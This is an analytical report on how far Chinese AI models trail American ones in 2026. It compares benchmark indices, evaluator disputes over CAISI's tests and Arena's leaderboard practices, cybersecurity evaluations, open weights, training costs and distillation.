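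Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points on its index, ranking it third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The best Chinese model before it, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51, so the release cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models from 9 points to 3. Six companies, four American and two Chinese, then had a model above 50. Artificial Analysis noted that one or two companies had held the frontier of the index for most of the time since late 2022.

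Kimi K3 was strongest at practical work. It ranked first on an office automation test, with 53%, and scored 1,668 on a set of professional tasks, between Claude Opus 4.8 (1,600) and Fable 5 (1,760). It also entered Arena's web development leaderboard in first place, with a preliminary rating of 1,679, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It was weaker on reliability. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know, and K3's rate was 51%, up from 39% for Kimi K2.6.

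In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that China trailed the US by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. On the first index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, and Fable 5, released 37 days before it. Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the first available benchmark results and got 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), compared with 160 for Fable 5. Those early results included a poor one on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

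Moonshot's own comparison supports the same conclusion as the ECI, at least for the very top of the field. Moonshot chose the 35 benchmarks itself, yet K3 beat Fable 5, the best American model, on only 12 of them. It beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

The Korea Times reported that K3 was ninth by mid-September. Artificial Analysis had revised its index in August, but most models moved by less than a point and the leaders stayed the same, so that revision, at least, can't explain the drop. K3 had not become worse. It ranked third for about eight weeks after 16 July, from one week after OpenAI's release until the next round of American models came out.

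Comparing index scores from April and July can also mislead. Kimi K2.6 had 54 points in April. In July K3 scored 57, a gain of 13 over K2.6, which puts K2.6 at 44. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 52 to 44 in the same period. Neither model had changed, so Artificial Analysis must have changed the tests or their weights. GPT-5.5 lost fewer points. It had 60 in April, and in July Artificial Analysis described K3's 57 as comparable to GPT-5.5's score. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 was 6 points on the April version of the index and probably 10 or more on the July version.

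### A record low in October and talk of nine months in November

On 5 October 2026, Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap between the US and China at a record low of 3%. The same measure stood at 15% early in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, and at 9% in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported the June figure, then a record low.

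The 3% comes from one benchmark, LiveBench, and one Chinese model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. This percentage is meaningful because LiveBench scores, unlike Arena's ratings, have a real zero. Because both scores are near the top of the scale, the relative gap is larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of full marks, about 14% more than the 16.6 points Anthropic's model lost.

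V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Lea cautioned that such rankings shift. He also concluded more broadly that China's progress casts doubt on how long American supremacy in AI can last, but 2.3 points is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Experts in China assessed the gap differently. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both estimates fall outside Epoch's range of four to 14 months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to US models in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His distinction fits the scores better than a single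 number of months, because Chinese models have come closest to US models on exam questions and Arena's everyday requests.

But seven weeks later, on 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, and argues that tighter export controls and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. This forecast holds only if those restrictions work as intended. The only measured figure in the article is Epoch's, a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

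The article also gives the current scores on Artificial Analysis's index: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap of 18 points is six times as large as in July, but part of the growth comes from a new version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and its successor scored 47 in November. Unless Moonshot made its model worse, the new version lowered the score of a model of this quality by at least ten points. Some of the growth reflects progress in the United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within nine days in November. Separating the two effects would require the July models' scores on the new version.

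Tom's Hardware suggests that the new version counts against Chinese models partly because of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. This effect is limited because the hallucination rate makes up only 5% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that makes things up half the time, as K3 did in July, loses 2.5 points out of 100. Even if Fable 5.2 never hallucinated, that would explain only about a seventh of an 18-point gap. Most of the difference has to come from the rest of the index, three quarters of which is office work, coding and science.

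A score of 47 against 65 is a gap of 28% when measured as a share of the leader's score, as Bloomberg does. China's shortfall therefore appears to grow from 3% in early October to 28% in late November, mostly because the second figure comes from a different and harder test.

The newest estimates, from December, are much less dramatic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. That description matches Epoch's index, so both articles probably report the same measurement. Either way, the lag is close to the average since 2023.

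| Measure | Date | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | May 2023 | GPT-4 (1,322) | ChatGLM-6B | At least 174 points |
| Arena | February 2025 | o1 (1,405) | DeepSeek-R1 (1,400) | 5 points |
| ECI | July 2025 | Grok 4 (147.4) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.3) | 2 points |
| ECI | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | 9 points |
| Arena | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464) | 39 points |
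| Artificial Analysis index | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (60) | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro (54) | 6 points |
| Artificial Analysis index, revised | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (60) | Kimi K3 (57) | 3 points |
| ECI, with scaling01's estimate for K3 | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (160) | Kimi K3 (155.5) | 4.5 points |
| LiveBench | September 2026 | Anthropic's best model (83.4) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (81.1) | 2.3 points |
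| Artificial Analysis index, new version | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 points |

The gap in points drops on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and climbs again with each American release. On the ECI, it grew from 2 points to 9 between July and November 2025. On Artificial Analysis's index, it dropped from 9 points to 3 when K3 came out, but K3 had fallen out of the top eight within two months. Reports of convergence tend to follow a Chinese release, when the gap is at its smallest, while the pessimistic report of November 2026 came ten days after the last of three American releases.

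This timing may explain part of a puzzle Qian raises in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Evaluations over the past year have consistently had Chinese models behind, yet commentators have kept describing China as "catching up". Both can be accurate if each new Chinese flagship closes most of the gap for a few weeks. Chinese models keep reaching the level American models had already reached, and for more than three years they have done so about seven months later on average. July's trend lines are a reason not to read more into any one narrowing of the gap. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01's projection had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but the same method produced no crossing on the ECI.

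### Other countries

Stanford HAI presents the 2026 rankings as showing convergence, with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 Arena points of each other. The year before, the top four models were about 97 points apart. Competition at the top has therefore become much closer, but all four companies are American.

France comes next after the United States and China in the same chart. Mistral AI's best model had 1,416 points in March 2026, 87 behind Claude Opus 4.6 and 48 behind Dola-Seed. Voters would have preferred Claude's answer to Mistral's about 62% of the time, and Dola-Seed's to Mistral's about 57%. Mistral was only 8 points behind DeepSeek and 81 ahead of Meta, whose last major release was nearly a year old. Mistral's score was slightly higher than the 1,405 points that the leading American model had 13 months earlier, in February 2025. Mistral's score predates Mistral Large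 4, which came out in October 2026.

Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores 134.9 on the ECI in Epoch AI's table, 12 points below OpenAI's o3, then three weeks old, and about 4.5 below the best Chinese models. American developers had reached that level eight months earlier, with o1-preview in September 2024. This eight-month lag and the later figure of about a year come from different scales, so they do not show that France's lag grew. Medium 3 was also a mid-sized product, not the largest model Mistral could build, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 124.9 to 136.5.

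France has clearly lost ground to China. Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, was for a time the best open-weight model in Stanford HAI's Arena series. Models from Alibaba and Z.ai later took that position, and in March 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5 was 38 points ahead of Mistral's best model.

As of November 2026, no open-weight model from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, India, Canada or France can have scored more than 31 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That month, Artificial Analysis gave 31 points to Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines, and announced that it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model outside China once the company released the weights. Many of the best-known developers in these countries publish weights, including LG AI Research in South Korea, the Technology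 Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Preferred Networks in Japan, Sarvam AI in India and Cohere in Canada. Closed-weight models and models that Artificial Analysis has not tested could score higher.

The index is also a poor measure of what some of these developers are trying to do. It consists primarily of text-based tasks in English, and Artificial Analysis measures other languages in a separate multilingual index that includes Korean, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic. A score of 31 therefore does not show how well a model built mainly for Korean or Hindi speakers serves them. A government that wants such a model may care more about the language results than about the distance to the frontier.

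Model counts show how concentrated the field is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) lists 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. In 2025 the American count rose to 50 and the Chinese count doubled to 30, The Next Web reported. These counts include notable models of every kind, so they measure activity rather than the quality of each country's best model.

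The United Kingdom's position depends almost entirely on whether Google DeepMind is counted as British. Epoch lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the early 2026 table, two points above GPT-5.2, so the United Kingdom would have ranked first if DeepMind were counted as British.

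## Why evaluators disagree about the size of the gap

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 23 April 2026 with a table of its own test results, and CAISI published its assessment eight days later. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But in CAISI's own tests, the model was level with GPT-5, about eight months behind.

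In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning falls slightly short of GPT-5.4's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which it said suggested a lag of roughly three to six months. On DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* repeated the three-to-six-month estimate but added that the gap "feels further". Because DeepSeek never claimed to be only two months behind, the disagreement in months is smaller than CAISI's comparison suggests, but the difference between the two sets of scores still needs explaining.

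### The scores behind the eight months

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains and says it did not choose them based on results. On the three agentic tests, it ran every model in the same simple harness and capped how much text each could process. The cap was one million weighted tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on PortBench and the cybersecurity test, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified.

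Two of the nine benchmarks are held-out. One is the ARC Prize Foundation's "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other is PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
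|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
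| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |

The most useful comparison is with Opus 4.6, because DeepSeek's table includes it too. V4 Pro averages 88% to Opus's 87% on the first six benchmarks, but 41% to Opus's 56% on the last three. On the first six alone, the models look equal, roughly as they do in DeepSeek's table. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

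Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, objected that these three tests account for the huge difference in CAISI's overall scores. They are right about the arithmetic, but without the three hard tests CAISI would have had little to measure a gap with, because the other six are poor at telling models apart. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, averages 85% on those six, only seven points below OpenAI's flagship.

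### Selection, contamination, weakness or settings

DeepSeek might have selected results that flattered its model, but if so, it did this through its choice of subjects. Its table includes no cybersecurity test and no ARC-AGI-2, two of the three places where CAISI found a wide gap. The third, PortBench, was not available to DeepSeek. The table does include many results where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6. Opus scores higher on 13 of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both, and on seven of the nine agentic benchmarks, though five of those seven leads are under two percentage points.

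CAISI was also selective when it contrasted its results with DeepSeek's. It charted only the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, which makes the model look worse than the full suite does, although the full table is in the same announcement. The announcement does not give the date when CAISI committed to its suite.

Contamination would make a model look better on public tests than on held-out ones, and V4 Pro's software results fit this pattern. It trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 points on the held-out PortBench. CAISI found something similar with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI measured 42% on PortBench, far below the older Opus 4.6.

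Two findings count against contamination as the main explanation. First, V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark even though that benchmark is public. Second, American models show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's 74% and 44%. In the July results, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified but lost by 61% to 78% on PortBench. Either the American models are contaminated as well, or a model can be good at repairing existing software and much worse at rewriting a whole program.

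A developer can also tune a model to the style of a benchmark without training on its questions. Clark suspected this of Kimi K3, saying its brittleness "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'". He co-founded a competitor and was reporting an impression he had not tested.

Real weakness on long or unfamiliar tasks explains more of the table. The three wide gaps are on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, rewriting whole programs and difficult security challenges. The small gaps are on exam-style questions, where most models now score above 90%, and on fixing individual reported software problems. The UK AI Security Institute, using different tests, also found that open-weight models trailed by more on long tasks than on short ones. DeepSeek's own agentic results also fit this explanation, since its internal tests compared V4 Pro with older Claude models than its public table did.

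Test settings also affect the size of the gap, and SWE-bench Verified gives a rough idea of how much. DeepSeek reported scores of 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%, which widened the gap from 0.2 points to 5. DeepSeek had allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens, the amount of text the model can process at once. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributes this to its prompts, agent software and budgets. Chance may account for part of the difference, since CAISI later gave V4 Pro's score a margin of 2.8 points.

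A five-point effect is too small to explain gaps of 14 to 17 points. A tight token budget could lower scores more on harder tasks, which might include PortBench and the security test. It is a less likely explanation for ARC-AGI-2, because CAISI lists token budgets only for the three agentic tests.

Brand and Lambert think CAISI's and Epoch's evaluations understate what models can do because they use simple standard setups, while developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code. They cite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, which was ported from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, even though benchmark results suggest that such work is beyond current models. They want evaluators to run each model in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for it. This would probably raise all models' scores, and it isn't obvious that Chinese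 models would gain more. Brand thinks open-weight models are close to closed ones in true performance, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

Critics also make two narrower complaints. One is that CAISI averages ARC-AGI-2 results differently from the official leaderboard. It does so for every model, so this should change the level of the scores more than their order. The complaint about the cybersecurity score is more serious. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its results on the rest, without stating how many V4 Pro attempted. This benchmark is the only cybersecurity test in the nine-test table.

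The statistical model also deserves some caution. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were made for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may bunch together. CAISI's fit used 35 models, many fewer than the number of students an exam board would normally have.

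### An evaluator with an interest in the answer

Keeping PortBench's tasks secret protects them from contamination, but it also prevents DeepSeek or anyone else from checking whether they are fair. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but its July assessment still had only a few sentences about it. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence in this respect because CAISI did not write the puzzles. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on that benchmark.

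Critics also question CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the centre "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is fair, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's September 2025 press release on CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation included a promise that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". Chinese sources have the opposite interest. The state-run China Daily opened its October article on the gap with a figure of 3%, the smallest in circulation.

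CAISI took some steps to treat the Chinese models fairly. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 90.1%) to rule out errors. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt; scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also published results that favour the Chinese models: V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

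Reproducing a GPQA score shows that the model was running properly, but GPQA is a multiple-choice exam and the dispute is about agentic work. CAISI's second check on GLM-5.2, a mathematics contest, was also an exam. SWE-bench Verified is the only agentic benchmark on which both CAISI and DeepSeek published a score for V4 Pro, and their scores differ by almost seven points.

Using a fixed suite also doesn't stop someone from choosing which evaluations to publish. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that CAISI had reportedly been blocked from publishing model assessments. He also noted that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days in April and that the next had resigned in July after three months. Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied on press reports. If those reports are accurate,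 the published evaluations may be incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell whether the missing ones would make the gap look larger or smaller.

### The dispute over Arena

Arena avoids some of these problems because thousands of visitors write the questions and judge the answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it has others. They studied two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten active in the first three months of 2025.

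Testing many versions can raise a developer's best score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating depends partly on which visitors turned up and what they asked. A developer that submits 27 versions and keeps the highest score will usually have better luck than one that submits a single version. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

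The size of the advantage in practice is much less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, as the site was then called, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

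Luck alone would produce a gain of about 11 points. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings will be about 14 points too high on average. The larger estimates are possible only if voters really do prefer some versions to others. In that case the winning version deserves most of its higher score, and LMArena sees nothing wrong with a developer using the site to find it. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer without the same opportunity will rank lower even if its models are equally good.

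LMArena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the higher of two scores benefits from any chance difference between them.

The second complaint is about data. Developers who serve a model to Arena through their own interface can see what visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of its votes. Adding the fully open models to the open-weight ones brings Singh and colleagues' figure to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

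To test whether Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small one. With no Arena data, it won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model of similar size. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on the exam benchmark MMLU fell slightly. So the model learned to answer in the style the test rewards, with no sign that it became more knowledgeable. LMArena objected that the comparisons came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, but a correlation across many models does not guarantee that a model trained for one would gain as much on the other.

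Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a Canadian developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI, and that the same testing was open to any developer.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April policy (Arena, 2026) requires a developer to confirm in writing that the version tested before release is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. This deals with the accusation against Llama 4, but a developer can still test many versions and release the best.

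Effects of this size could matter for the measured gap between the United States and China. The heaviest private testers that Singh and colleagues identified were Meta, Google and Amazon, all American, so any bias in early 2025 probably favored American models. Even LMArena's 11 points would be more than double the 5-point American lead of February 2025, but a little over a quarter of the 39-point lead of March 2026.

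### Cybersecurity and the choice of domain

Even a fair test measures only the skills it covers. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, criticized treating the gap as a single distance because it hides which capabilities are behind. Cybersecurity is the best-documented example, because two governments have tested it both separately and jointly.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and each model got five attempts at each task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, and V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

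The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must complete a long sequence of steps by itself. The one the institute describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, which is outside the institute's headline estimate and close to CAISI's figure of eight.

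UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks the security skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. The institute thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not adapt its setup to them.

The narrowing of the gap is less certain than the current estimate of four to seven months. The earlier estimate of six to ten months comes from internal tests that UK AISI has not published in detail, and the newer one rests on two models. Both models were catching up with American models released before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever recorded. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the newer estimate as a finding about Chinese AI in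 general, although UK AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other skills.

CAISI's chart for V4 Pro seems to show the gap widening, as both The Decoder and Brand and Lambert read it, whereas UK AISI found it narrowing. These findings are compatible because CAISI's chart measures the gap in points across five domains, and UK AISI measures it in months in one domain. If progress at the frontier speeds up, the gap can grow in points while it shrinks in months. The Decoder also noted that the gap stayed roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

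The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, in the same month that it topped Arena's web development ranking. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 tasks. K3 did not reach that level on any task. On the 32-step network, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so six and seven times.

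UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary because they could run only some of their tests, given how K3 was hosted. The size of the gap also depends on which American models K3 is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. K3 would be 6 to 9 points behind those two, but it was 44 points behind the strongest American models. The two rounds of testing differed, but GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second, so a rough comparison is probably reasonable.

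A weak cyber score may also be partly deliberate, as Moonshot says it is for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro. The Decoder has a different explanation for K3: Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, which would contain little offensive security work because Anthropic blocks requests for it. The scores fit that explanation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into security.

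The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the 76% measures what the models can do without the safeguards that customers' versions have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work. The difference in what the models will do for an ordinary user is therefore smaller than 44 points, and on some requests the Chinese model may do more.

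## What narrows the gap and what widens it

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, so the factors narrowing and widening the gap have roughly balanced. Open weights, published methods, cheaper training, distillation and researchers who change employers all spread the leaders' advances to followers. A chip shortage slows the followers, and AI systems that speed up their own developers' research could let the leaders pull away. The balance may be shifting, because in autumn 2026 American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and the US government restricted chip rentals abroad.

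### Open weights and published methods

When a developer publishes a model's weights, competitors can take the finished model and train it further, which skips the most expensive stage of the work. When it publishes its methods, they can skip the experiments that failed. The strongest American models are closed, so much of this sharing now comes from Chinese companies and helps them keep up with each other. Developers in both countries also start from similar text. Qian writes that they pretrain on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, and that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns basic abilities from huge amounts of text. Post-training then refines it for particular tasks.)

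It is hard to say how much open-weight models narrow the gap between countries. Analysts can measure how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, which shows how strong a model any newcomer can start from. Stanford HAI put the closed models' lead on Arena at 0.5% in August 2024 and 3.4% in March 2026. The closed model's expected share of votes against the open-weight model rose from about 51% to 57%.

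Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of about three months and 7 points on the ECI between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, it estimated averages of four months and 8 points. The extra month is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the earlier estimate had a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

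The 8-point gap implies a lag longer than four months, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. The main reason for the difference is that Epoch is lenient about ties when it counts months. It refits the index many times to resampled benchmark results and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. A model that is probably worse than the older one can therefore still pass. The 8 points are simply the difference between scores. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The remaining month could come from applying a pace measured over almost two years to a five-month window.

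Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the leniency can matter. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old, so the strict rule put K2.6 five months behind. Given the wide intervals, K2.6 could plausibly have come out ahead of December's GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) in 5% of the refits. The lag would then be counted from the release of the next better models on 5 February, making it about two and a half months.

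The open–closed gap and the gap between the United States and China overlap because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but they can move separately. In summer 2024 an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, briefly closed the open–closed gap. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model for seven weeks, and Arena's 0.5% dates from those weeks. Writers often quote open–closed figures as if they described the United States and China. Tom's Hardware, for example, used Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models as the gap between "Eastern and Western frontier intelligence". Epoch's estimates of four months for open-weight models and seven months for China cover different periods and use different rules for ties, so they do not show that Chinese models are further behind than open-weight ones.

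### Cheaper training

Followers benefit from arriving later because reaching the same capability takes less computing power each year. Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea of how much less. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and scored 126 on the ECI. Fifteen months later, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.5 with about a seventh as many operations. The difference may be larger among recent models. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, with an eleventh of the computing power that Epoch estimates for GPT-5. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

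Better methods account for only part of the saving in these ratios. A developer short of chips also has a strong reason to build a leaner model, and training on another model's answers saves computing that the estimate leaves out.

Falling training costs do not by themselves help followers catch up, because the leader's costs fall too. A leader with the same methods as its followers and ten times the chips can spend the savings on a more capable model. Cheaper training does make it affordable for followers to stay a fixed distance behind.

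### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many requests, such as programming problems, and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then discards answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run, and trains its own model to produce the rest. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, from a country where the competitor does not offer it.

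Distillation helps mainly with post-training, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's fell from 67% to 7%. Distillation is therefore probably more useful now than when DeepSeek built R1.

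### The accusations and the evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That averages at most 26 exchanges per account per day, about what a keen human user might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

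After Kimi K3's release in July, some people suggested that Moonshot had reached the frontier through distillation. Moonshot rejected this, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times.

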